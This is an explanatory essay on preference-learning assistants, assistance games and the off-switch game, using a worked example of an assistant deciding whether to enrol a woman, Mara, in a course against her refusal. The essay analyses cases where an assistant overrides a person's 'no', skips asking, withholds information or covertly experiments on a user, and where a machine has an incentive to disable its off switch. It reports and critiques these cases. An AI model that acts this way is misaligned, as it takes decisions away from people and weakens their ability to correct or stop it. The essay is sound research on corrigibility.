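# Preference-learning assistants and human authority over values

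## What are preference-learning assistants, and what makes someone the source of values?

Preference-learning assistants are AI systems designed to satisfy the preferences of one or more people, rather than to pursue a fixed goal. They have to infer these preferences from what people do and say, because nobody can supply a complete list. Designers more often write down an objective for the machine to optimize. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with that approach using a textbook example of a vacuum robot. If the robot is rewarded for the act of cleaning up dirt, it does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

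Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-author of that paper, is the best-known advocate of having machines learn the objective instead. His proposal raises a question about authority. If a person says one thing and the machine's best estimate of that person's preferences points the other way, which one determines what the machine does? People who call the human "the source of values" in such a system could mean several things, and some of them are compatible with the machine following its estimate every time the two conflict.

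### Inferring goals from behaviour

Planning in AI usually starts from a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and works out which actions score well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the actions and infers a reward function that would explain them. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) traces his own version to discussions in 1997 with two colleagues who studied how animals move. They hoped to train simulated insects to move like real ones but did not know what reward the real ones were optimizing, so Russell set out to infer it from their behaviour.

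The same book has a homelier case. Robbie, a robot, has to work out how much Harriet prefers aisle seats to window seats. An airline gives Harriet a window seat and she accepts it without opening the seat map. Had she cared much about the aisle she would probably have looked, so Robbie shifts weight towards the possibility that she is indifferent or even likes windows. With θ (theta) standing for her unknown preferences, the rule is Bayes' theorem:

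new weight on θ ∝ (chance of this behaviour if θ is right) × (old weight on θ)

The middle factor is the *human model*, the machine's assumption about how preferences produce behaviour. If that assumption is wrong, Robbie can calculate correctly and still reach an unfounded conclusion. For example, if Harriet never opens seat maps, whatever she wants, her silence is no evidence of whether she wants an aisle seat.

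Developers already use a related method to train large language models. People choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then tune the language model using those predictions (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*).

### The assistance game

Inverse reinforcement learning on its own makes a poor assistant. A robot that watches someone's morning routine and adopts the reward function it infers will try to get coffee for itself. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of the 2016 paper, described the result to the podcast host Daniel Filan as a robot that washes its own face and then tries to drink the coffee. This is easy to fix by having the robot serve the person's reward without adopting it. A deeper defect is that the method assumes people act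 as though no robot were there, whereas someone who knows that a machine is learning from them will slow down, explain things and show it where the spare coffee is.

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors therefore recast the problem as a game for two players with one payoff. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, and Russell now calls it an *assistance game*. (Hadfield-Menell uses the newer name more broadly, with CIRL as the simplest case, a difference that does not affect the question of authority.) Formally, a game is a tuple ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, r}, P₀, γ⟩, where

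- S is the set of world states s;
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the robot;
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) gives the probability of the next state, given the present one and both players' actions;
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters θ, and r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward function that θ selects;
- P₀ is the probability distribution over opening states and values of θ, which both players know;
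- γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

The initial state and θ are drawn from P₀, and only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose an action, see each other's action, and receive the same reward r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). The robot's policy takes only the observed states and actions as input, not the reward. An optimal pair of policies maximizes the expected discounted sum of the shared reward.

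In a toy example from the paper, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The parameter θ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the person cares about paperclips relative to staples, so that p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. The person moves first and can make two items in any mix. The robot then moves once, and can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Its best choice is 50 of each if its average estimate of θ lies between 4/9 and 5/9, 90 paperclips if the estimate is higher, and 90 staples if it is lower. The person's two items add little value themselves and matter mainly for what the robot infers about θ from them. After making them, the person has no further say.

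Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human gains by teaching the robot. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) measures this gain in a simulated kitchen, where the cook has one of four recipes in mind and the robot starts with no information about which one. When the cook acted partly to inform the robot, and the robot interpreted the actions accordingly, the pair finished the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% under standard inverse reinforcement learning. In a simpler version with two recipes, the cook can shift the robot's estimate from salad to soup just by waiting a turn instead of adding spinach. The cook was simulated with a formula for slightly noisy choice. With a much noisier formula, the success rates dropped to 29% and 24%, so the method may work less well with real cooks.

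### Russell's three principles

Russell condenses the approach into three principles. He offers them as a guide for researchers, and explicitly not as laws for machines to follow.

1. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the "ultimate source of information" about them.

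The wording has shifted over the years. In 2016, in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Russell wrote of human *values*, and in conference slides the following January Russell (2017) called behaviour the "best" source of information about them. *Human Compatible* drops "values" to keep moral preconceptions out. By a preference Russell means something very broad: if you could watch two films, each showing in full a life you might lead, your preference is whichever life you would pick. The stronger word "ultimate" fits an argument in the book that a preference with no effect on any choice, actual or hypothetical, would probably be meaningless. ("Hypothetical" leaves the door open to idealized preferences, meaning what people would want under improved conditions.)

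Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell counts as another assistance game, treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence about the one the designer meant, not as the goal itself. This extends the method beyond what people do to include the objectives they specify.

### Evidence, standard and authority

The principles secure something narrower than human control, although the phrase "ultimate source" can suggest that they put people in charge. A person can have three roles in relation to such a machine. The person serves as *evidence* when their behaviour informs the machine, as the *standard* when their preferences define success, and as an *authority* when their decisions bind the machine.

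Researchers studied the movements of the cockroaches on the treadmill only as evidence of their goals, and nobody proposed to serve those goals. Under Russell's principle about behaviour, humans also provide evidence, since the machine will observe what they do to estimate what they prefer. Only his principle about the machine's objective sets people apart from the cockroaches, by making human preferences the measure of success. Russell draws the contrast himself when he explains that the machine will be beneficial to humans "rather than to, say, cockroaches." But this does not give people the right to give the machine orders, just as a trustee who manages money for a small child must serve the child's interests without taking instructions from the child.

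*Human Compatible* describes a corrupt official who demands bribes for building permits because his salary will not pay for his children's university education. Russell writes that a machine observing him will learn that he badly wants his children to do well, rather than learning to take bribes, and will find ways to help that leave others no worse off. The machine treats the official's conduct as evidence and his hopes for his children as the standard, but his decision to ask for the money does not determine what it should do. Most readers will be glad of that in this case, but they may be less glad when a machine treats a harmless decision about someone's own life the same way.

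Designers can separate an assistant's authority from what it learns about its user. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Dias Ferreira (2026) proposes an assistant that acts under a revocable mandate and learns about its user from experience, but whose scope of authority changes only through explicit approval, never as a by-product of learning. The proposal is theoretical, comes from a company author, and has no experiments behind it. It shows that this separation is possible in a formal design, but not what such an assistant would be like to live with. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) raises nearly the same distinction as a question about whether "control" means dictating what other things do or achieving what we want.

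*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against treating preferences as basic, whether in describing people, learning about them or deciding what ought to happen. If that is right, a machine could satisfy someone's preferences perfectly and still pursue the wrong goal. The question of whose decision is binding would still arise.

### Two tests, and Mara's course

Two tests distinguish the standard from the authority. The *preference test* is whether the outcome would change if the person's preferences were different. The *decision test* is whether it would change if the person decided differently while the machine's estimate of those preferences stayed the same. A light switch passes both unless the person's hand slips, since the light follows the hand. A machine with a fixed objective fails both. Russell writes that assuming perfect knowledge of the objective "decouples the machine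 from the human".

Suppose an assistant is considering whether to enrol a woman named Mara in a year-long course. It estimates that the course is worth +10 to her with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, where not enrolling counts as 0. Mara can say yes or no.

In the assistance game, θ is the true one of the two values, and the probabilities describe the assistant's uncertainty about θ. Mara knows θ in the basic game, but a real Mara might not, because she has not taken the course. She may also say no because it is late and she has had a bad day.

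The preference test is whether the assistant would treat a Mara who would be miserable on the course differently from one who would love it. It would, so long as the difference shows up somewhere in Mara's behaviour and the human model correctly relates that behaviour to her preferences. People are therefore the standard only to the extent that the assistant has evidence of what they want.

The decision test holds the estimate fixed at 0.7 and 0.3 and changes Mara's answer from yes to no. Her answer would normally move the estimate, but the assistant could realistically attribute the "no" to tiredness and leave the probabilities where they were.

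A result in the 2016 paper bears directly on that version. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that every CIRL game has an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's choice depends only on the current state of the world and on its belief about θ. Under such a policy, Mara's decision can reach the robot's conduct by two routes. It can change the belief, which is to say that it works as evidence. Or it can change the state of the world, as when she cancels the payment or pulls the plug. Close both routes and her "no" makes no difference to what the robot does. The theorem guarantees only that some optimal pair has this form, so it does not exclude equally good policies that give her word more weight. Still, nothing in the shared reward makes her word binding. Designers who want it to bind have to write that into the rules of the game, for instance by making enrolment impossible without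 her signature. (Mara may well prefer to have the last word, but in this framework that is one more preference for the assistant to estimate.)

The decision test can fail too. If Mara says yes to whatever the assistant suggests, her approval is binding, but the decision is hardly hers. She would lack what *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, calls "sourcehood", a term from philosophy for the extent to which a person is the ultimate source of their own actions.

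### The worry, and a first reply

Suppose the assistant enrols Mara even though she said "no". The worry is serious because the assistant may have followed all three of Russell's principles in doing so. It never has access to Mara's preferences, only to an estimate of them that depends partly on developers' assumptions about how people err. Because the assistant maximizes value according to this estimate, the estimate is the *operative value*, the quantity that actually determines the action, whatever the designers say the machine serves. The assistant treats her refusal as one more observation. If it was confident enough beforehand and its model of humans allows for mistakes, it can treat the refusal as a mistake. It interprets any protest through the same model. Short of physically stopping the machine, all she can do is give it more evidence to interpret. The assistant overrules her in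 her own name, using a theory of what she "really" wants that she is in no position to contradict, which makes it harder to recognize as an opponent than an openly hostile machine.

Researchers who work within the framework acknowledge two difficulties. Benavoli and colleagues, summarizing earlier results, note that a robot has less incentive to defer to a person when it is too certain of what the person wants and has been told that the person is irrational. Russell told Quanta Magazine that human behaviour is so far from rational that reconstructing people's true preferences could be very hard.

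Defenders argue that the assistant has no interests that could compete with Mara's. In a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell says the key difference between the assistant and an employee is that the robot "has no interests of its own." An employee might ignore instructions in order to protect a career, but the assistant has nothing to protect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw the same contrast with economists' models of bosses and workers, in which conflict arises because workers have their own desires. In AI, they argue, misalignment comes "entirely from the information asymmetry". The machine doesn't even need to value its own survival for its own sake. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell said that Isaac Asimov's law requiring robots to preserve themselves is strictly unnecessary, since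 a machine that serves human preferences will stay in working order whenever people need it to.

On this view, the assistant doesn't adopt its developers' values either. The magazine editor Nathan Gardels reports in *Human-Compatible AI* that he asked Russell which values a machine should align with. Russell answered that he knows of nobody in the field who plans to install a single universal set. Russell's book proposes a separate model for each person that predicts which life that person would prefer. So if the assistant is wrong about Mara, it has made a factual mistake, and finding the mistake serves both her interests and the assistant's objective.

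That is a good answer to the fear of a machine with a rival agenda, but I doubt it would satisfy Mara. An assistant with no interests of its own can still misjudge what she values, and as long as it does, it will pursue something she does not value as steadily as if it had an agenda. If its estimate is right, she gets a good year, but her refusal still had no effect. The absence of rival values therefore matters for the preference test but not for the decision test. Russell also replies that an assistant with real doubts about what Mara wants can expect to serve her better by letting her stop it, an argument he and his colleagues worked out in the off-switch game.

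## Why would an uncertain assistant let people overrule it?

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model a machine's decision about whether to leave a person able to stop it. They devised the game in response to an old worry about machines resisting shutdown. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist, even if it has no survival instinct. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A machine that takes its objective for granted has an incentive to disable its off switch unless the person who controls the switch never makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors wanted to know whether doubt about the objective would change that incentive.

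### Three moves

A robot has one possible action in view, such as enrolling Mara in her course. Let U be what the action is worth to the person. She knows U but cannot write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person. Both players then receive U.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0.
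- It can switch itself off, for 0.

Let π(U) be the probability that the person lets an action worth U go ahead. The robot's incentive to defer, Δ (delta), is what it expects from waiting minus the best it can expect without her:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here E means the average over the robot's beliefs. If Δ is positive, the robot does best to wait. If Δ is negative, it acts when E[U] is positive and switches itself off when E[U] is negative. Even switching itself off is a failure to defer, because a person who would have said yes never gets to decide.

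Now suppose the person is rational, in the sense that she allows the action when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Under the paper's Theorem 1, the incentive becomes

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

The left-hand term is the benefit she gains by letting the robot act when it would otherwise have shut itself down. The right-hand term is the harm she prevents by stopping the robot when it would otherwise have acted. Neither term can be negative, so waiting is never worse than acting or shutting down. It is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes, even if it is 99% sure the action is good.

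The proof closely parallels a standard result in decision theory: free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, because the decision-maker can always ignore it. The robot learns from the person's choice whether U is positive or negative, which is all it needs to decide well. The argument depends on her choice tracking U. If lightning hit the switch with some fixed probability, waiting would give the robot only a fraction of E[U], and it could always do at least as well by acting or shutting down.

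According to Corollary 1, a robot that is certain of U does best to wait only if the person is rational, and even then waiting gains it nothing. If there is any chance that she will choose wrongly, the robot should take the choice away from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the passenger a big red off switch. Few people would disagree, but the corollary also applies to an adult whom the machine takes to be fallible.

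### Asking Mara

The assistant estimates that Mara's course is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Enrolling her without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and leaving her alone is worth 0. If Mara never errs, she will accept the course if it is good and decline it if it is bad, so asking her is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average. Δ is therefore 7 − 1 = 6, which is the average harm her refusals prevent (0.3 × 20).

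Now suppose that she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the course is good or bad. Asking is then worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

Asking Mara beats acting without her as long as e is below 6/13, or about 0.46. She can be wrong almost half the time and still be worth asking, because the expected gain from acting, 7, is only slightly larger than the expected loss, 6.

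The game does not let the assistant ask Mara and then ignore her answer, which was the original worry. Adding that move would not help her. If the assistant hears "no" and updates on it by Bayes' theorem, it still expects enrolment to do her good exactly when e is above 6/13. The same threshold determines whether it asks her at all, so it would disregard her refusal only in cases where it would not have asked.

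In this calculation, e is the assistant's assumption about how often Mara is wrong, and it may be false. If she is wrong 10% of the time but the assistant assumes 50%, it will enrol her without asking. She then gets 1 on average, when asking would have given her 5.7. The assumed error rate comes from the assistant's model of human behaviour, so a developer's guess about how tired people answer questions can determine whether Mara has a say.

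The value of asking also depends on which mistakes she makes. Let r be the probability that she refuses a good course and y the probability that she accepts a bad one. Asking is then worth 7(1 − r) − 6y. If her only mistake is refusing good courses, the assistant should keep asking unless she refuses more than six in seven of them. If she agrees to everything, asking is worth 1, the same as not asking.

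Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a milder kind of error, which becomes rarer as the stakes rise:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The person is almost perfectly rational when β is close to 0 and chooses almost at random when it is very large. With β = 10, Mara would refuse the good course about 27% of the time and accept the bad one about 12% of the time, so asking her would be worth about 4.4. This formula suits slips of attention but is less suited to someone who is consistently mistaken about what she will enjoy, because it makes her most reliable when the most is at stake.

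If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive splits into two parts:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope π′ measures how quickly the person's probability of allowing an action rises with the action's value. A correction is any choice that reverses the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if corrections were random. The first term offsets that loss and grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's choices follow U.

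Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the effect of making the robot more doubtful than its evidence warrants, in a version where it receives a noisy signal of a customer's preferences. Extra doubt strengthened the robot's incentive to defer to people but eventually made it less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the signal justified. A company selling such an assistant would therefore have a commercial reason to minimize artificial doubt.

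### Other models of human error

Game theory usually assumes rational players, but the person in the original game is sometimes irrational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) removes this inconsistency by treating an erring person as a rational one with a random utility function, who maximizes U with some probability and −U otherwise. The robot's beliefs no longer have to follow a normal distribution. The robot needs five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the probability that the person chooses correctly in each case. For Mara, these numbers give the formula with r and y.

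The change doesn't affect the arithmetic, because with only two options a mistake can only mean picking the other one. But when Mara maximizes −U, she is playing a zero-sum game against her assistant, so Wängberg and colleagues treat the game as non-cooperative. They find this reasonable because conflict arises when robot and human have "different ideas about what is good" for the human. Descriptions of an override in terms of shared reward are usually less frank about this conflict.

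Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that people who err are not trying to minimize their own utility, and that the robot in the 2017 version never learns anyone's preferences. In their model, the person first signals her preferences by choosing between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot uses these choices to estimate her utility function, then proposes a new recipe and decides whether to make it, leave things as they are, or let her choose. Her choices are noisy, and she is most likely to err when she values two options almost equally.

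The main results still hold. Deferring is always optimal if the person is rational and the robot uncertain, and never optimal if she is fallible and the robot certain. If she is fallible and the robot uncertain, the answer depends on the numbers, as it did for Mara. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her utility, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty, by any of three methods, sometimes did. In this model, an engineer's choice of how to store an estimate can be enough to stop the robot from ever deferring.

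The same model shows how much the original theorem depends on the assumption that asking places no burden on the person. If every message interrupts her, a robot that is certain of her preferences will never defer, even if she is perfectly rational, because it would learn nothing from her answer. An uncertain robot defers only if the expected benefit outweighs the burden of the interruption. Asking a faultless Mara is worth 6 more than acting, which is enough to justify a sizable interruption, but many everyday decisions matter too little to justify interrupting her.

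Benavoli and colleagues also consider people who cannot always rank the options. In one version, a person cannot tell two recipes apart if their values to her differ by less than some threshold, so she selects both. A robot that is certain of her utility should not defer in those cases, but it has no reason to bypass her when the difference is large enough for her to notice. In another version, she has several competing utilities, such as taste and health. Deferring to a rational person is then "never dominated", meaning that no alternative is better for her. This guarantee is weaker than the original because other options may also be undominated, in which case the calculation gives the robot no reason to prefer deference. Benavoli and colleagues expect that robots would defer more often when people have several utilities, since these are harder to estimate than one, but they don't prove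 it.

### Assumptions about the machine

All these models vary the assumptions about the human. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) instead gives two reasons why the machine might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

The first reason applies if Mara never errs. Asking her then turns out at least as well as either alternative, whether the course is good or bad, so the assistant needs almost no theory of rational choice to see that it should ask. Once she can err, asking may turn out worse, and the assistant's choice depends on how it weighs its chances. The calculation above assumed that it maximizes the average. Suppose instead that it is extremely cautious, which its designers might well have thought of as a safety feature, and ranks each option by its worst possible outcome. Asking a fallible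 Mara could end at −20, while leaving her alone guarantees 0, so this assistant would never ask her, even if she erred only once in a thousand times.

Neth's other reason is that the machine may not expect to learn much from the person's decision. Theorem 1 treats that decision as a perfect indicator of whether U is positive, but an assistant may believe that Mara's answer mainly reveals her mood. It could then see little point in asking her, even if it highly valued learning about her preferences. This amounts to a high value of e. The off-switch theorem is conditional, so a proof that some future machine will defer would also have to show that the machine reasons in the assumed way and trusts the person's answers enough.

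### Private information

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. A capable assistant will often know things she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can lead the assistant to stop deferring to her, even when she is perfectly rational and both players want the same outcome.

In one of their examples, an assistant has some code that will delete files for a user. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant knows whether the code is of a legacy type, which works only on 1.0, or a modern type, which works only on 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values (not running it is worth 0):

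| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked and must decide from her version number alone. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. The average value over all four cases is 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user can then infer from the question that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the best possible in this game. However, legacy code sometimes runs on version 2.0 and fails, which she would have prevented if she had been asked and had known the code was legacy.

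The assistant stays silent in some cases so that its questions are informative in the others, not because it distrusts her judgment. If it could tell her which type of code it has, it could ask every time, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, some optimal arrangement has it always defer. They also prove that if the person can tell the assistant everything she has observed, some optimal arrangement has it never defer.

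Partial remedies are less dependable. Giving a person more information, for example, can make an assistant defer to her less, as happens in a variant with three system versions. When the user sees only the first digit of her version number, the assistant does best to ask every time, for an average payoff of 1. When she sees the whole number, it does best to run one type of code without asking, for an average of 4/3. With the full number, the pair can avoid only the one combination that crashes her computer, but to do so she must infer the type of code from whether the assistant asks.

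Giving the assistant less information or letting it send more messages can also make it defer less. In one constructed game, adding a single possible message changes the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting. These results show only that such games exist, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often anything similar arises in practice.

In each of these games, the assistant skips the question only where doing so gives the pair the highest possible average payoff, so a defender could reply that nobody has lost anything. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoff function may not capture everything the person cares about. A user might accept a slightly worse average payoff to be sure that nothing deletes her files without permission. The assistant will take that preference into account only if someone has included it in the payoffs.

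### Controlling what the person sees

An assistant can leave the final choice to a person and still influence it. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study assistants that give a person less information than they could have given without any other downside. They find three reasons why an assistant that fully shares the person's goals might do this.

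The simplest reason for an assistant to hide information from a user is to pass on what it knows. Suppose a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software but can't tell her. Its best option is to hide the incompatible ones, so that whatever she picks will work.

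An assistant may also interfere in order to learn. Suppose it needs to know whether a user prefers machines built around graphics processors or ordinary ones. Both machines on offer are ordinary, so her choice between them wouldn't show which kind she prefers. The assistant can find out by making one of them look like a graphics machine. It would then be experimenting on her without her knowledge, though only so that it can choose the right machine for her later.

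The remaining reason is human error. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command, one worth 0 and the other either 1 or 7. The full manual says which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary leaves out the amount. Suppose also that she errs more often when she believes less is at stake, as in the formula with β. With the summary, she always expects the better setting to be worth 4, and she averages about 3.93. With the manual, she makes more mistakes when the difference is only 1, and her average falls to about 3.86. The summary's advantage is tiny, but it is enough to make an optimal assistant withhold the manual.

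These results have important limits. If the assistant has no private information and the person plays optimally, it never needs to interfere. In one such example, the best assistant turns error logging back on so that the user can see whether an installation failed. The assistant also has no need to hide the incompatible versions if it can tell her what it knows without limit or effort. And if she knows the assistant's policy, she learns more from a filtered list than from a complete one, because she can infer that the missing versions would not have worked. Emmons and colleagues therefore call this interference rather than deception. They still expect the problem to matter in practice, since communication takes time and people and machines sometimes misunderstand each other.

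A user who chooses from the filtered list passes the decision test because the assistant installs whichever version she picks, but the assistant has already decided which versions she can pick from. If it showed Mara only the courses it expected her to enjoy, her "yes" or "no" would be binding, but she would never learn what other courses were available.

### When asking would achieve nothing

Private information can also keep a machine from asking when the person badly needs to be asked. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and the stack will probably fall. The operator can't see this, and the robot doesn't know how she weighs speed against safety.

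For the operator in the example, the grab is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is damaged, so she expects the grab to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would allow it. Asking her reduces the reward by 100, and it won't change her mind unless she treats the question as a warning. If she doesn't, the robot predicts her answer and goes ahead without asking to avoid losing the 100, even though it knows about the bracket and its only goal is her reward.

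The remedy is a shared understanding that the robot asks only when something is wrong. The operator would then stop the grab as soon as she heard the question. The robot puts the chance that she would mind the accident at 50%, and asking is worthwhile whenever that chance exceeds 100/840, or about 12%. If they don't start with this understanding, she may learn it gradually, either by seeing loads fall or because the robot keeps asking until she learns what its questions mean. Tong proves these results for a simplified setting but does not test them on real operators. The robot in the model can only proceed or ask, while the robot in the original game could also switch itself off, which might have prevented the accident.

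### Deference as the result of a calculation

Tong's robot fails to consult a person who would have been too trusting, while Mara's assistant might bypass her for being too fallible. Both compare the expected value of consulting someone with the expected value of going ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say explicitly that the incentive to defer comes from uncertainty about a person's preferences and the assumption that she is good at acting on them. It does not come from any right of hers to decide.

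The order of moves in the game reflects this. The assistant moves first, and Mara's refusal is final only if the assistant has chosen to wait, so the assistant determines whether her decision will count. It asks her if it puts her error rate at 45% and enrols her if it puts the rate at 47%, though her stake in her own year is the same in both cases. A rule that her refusal ends the matter would apply at any error rate. The assistant's choice also depends on its estimate of the course, and the 0.7 and 0.3 will change as it learns more about her.

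## What happens as the assistant grows confident?

An assistant that starts out unsure what Mara wants will learn from her, and the more it learns, the less reason it has to ask. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyzes where this learning leads when a robot receives a long series of orders from one person. The paper starts from the premise that a robot should obey in some cases but not others. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

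### Orders that a robot may ignore

At each step in their model, the person orders an action. The robot sees the order and then chooses what to do, which may be something else. The off-switch game had no such move. Only the person knows the shared reward, which here is a weighted sum of an action's features:

R(a) = θ · φ(a)

Here φ(a) lists the features of action a, and θ lists how much the person cares about each one. Milli and colleagues call the general version a supervision POMDP. A POMDP is a planning problem in which some facts are hidden. They mostly study a simpler version in which each step is a new problem that earlier actions don't affect.

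They compare a blindly obedient robot, which always follows the order, with one that uses inverse reinforcement learning. The learning robot estimates θ from all the orders so far and takes whichever action scores best on that estimate. Two quantities describe how it behaves:

obedience = P(action taken = action ordered)

autonomy advantage = E[reward of action taken − reward of action ordered]

A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so a robot must sometimes disobey the person to do better for her than one that always obeys.

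According to Theorem 1, the best possible robot acts on its average estimate of θ, given every order so far, and its autonomy advantage is never negative. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the expected reward of an action depends only on the average θ. The robot can always follow the order, so it does something else only when it expects a higher reward.

Theorem 2 describes the long-run behavior of any robot whose estimate settles on the true θ. The robot's autonomy advantage approaches its maximum, which is the gap between what a faultless person's orders would earn and what this person's orders earn. Its obedience approaches the probability that her order is optimal. If she orders the best action 60% of the time, the robot will eventually obey her 60% of the time, and in those cases it would have taken the same action without the order.

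Under Theorem 3, the best robot is blindly obedient if and only if the person is rational. If she never errs, every θ that fits her past orders also makes her latest order the best action, so the robot has no reason to disobey. If she errs, the robot will eventually disobey her.

Milli and colleagues also simulated the process with 10 actions, 10 features and β = 2, drawing θ and the features at random. The simulated person followed the noisy-choice formula, so she ordered an action worth 2 more than another about 2.7 times as often. The robot earned more than an obedient one would have, and its lead grew to the maximum as its obedience fell, until it followed only optimal orders. When the person made more mistakes, the robot's eventual lead was larger, but it took longer to reach because her orders were poorer evidence of what she wanted.

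How quickly obedience falls depends partly on how the robot estimates θ. The simulated robot used maximum likelihood, which picks the θ that makes the orders so far most probable. A robot using this method follows the first order whenever some θ would make that order the best action, and no other learning robot in the model is more obedient at that point. A robot that also weighs its prior expectations may reject even the first order.

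Designers can also delay the fall in obedience by making the robot obey blindly for an opening period, or with some probability that shrinks over time. But the robot gains the full autonomy advantage only if that probability reaches zero. Milli and colleagues want robots eventually to decide for themselves when to follow orders, but to err on the side of obedience until their models of people are better. Their simulated person had fixed preferences (θ), so the results describe the easiest case for a robot learning what someone prefers.

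### Mara refuses again

The same thing happens in Mara's case, where the course is worth either +10 or −20 to her. Suppose she answers wrongly 5% of the time either way, and has just said no. The assistant updates by Bayes' theorem. The table compares an assistant that was 70% confident beforehand that the course was worth +10 with one that was 99% confident.

| Step | Confidence 0.7 | Confidence 0.99 |
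|---|---|---|
| Course is good and she refuses | 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 | 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495 |
| Course is bad and she refuses | 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 | 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095 |
| She refuses | 0.035 + 0.285 = 0.32 | 0.0495 + 0.0095 = 0.059 |
| Course is good, given that she refuses | 0.035 / 0.32 ≈ 0.109 | 0.0495 / 0.059 ≈ 0.839 |
| Value of enrolling her anyway | 0.109 × 10 − 0.891 × 20 ≈ −16.7 | 0.839 × 10 − 0.161 × 20 ≈ +5.2 |

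When its prior confidence is 0.7, the assistant complies with Mara's refusal. At 0.99 it enrols her anyway, unless a rule binds it to accept her refusal. Mara is equally reliable in both columns, and only the assistant's prior confidence differs. Its decision switches at a confidence of 38/39, or about 97.4%.

A single earlier "yes" could be enough to make the assistant override a refusal. Suppose Mara had said yes to the same course last month, and the assistant treats her two answers as independent evidence about a fixed preference. The "yes" would have raised its confidence from 0.7 to about 0.978. Her "no" today would exactly cancel the "yes" and bring its confidence back to 0.7, where enrolling her is worth +1. So the assistant would enrol her even though her latest answer was no.

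*The Veto Variable* (2026) names overconfidence as one thing that weakens the off-switch result, but Mara's assistant doesn't need to be overconfident to overrule her. If it is perfectly calibrated and meets 10,000 people in her position, about 590 will refuse, 495 of them mistakenly and 95 rightly. Overruling all 590 gives the best average result, but it puts the 95 who were right to refuse through a miserable year.

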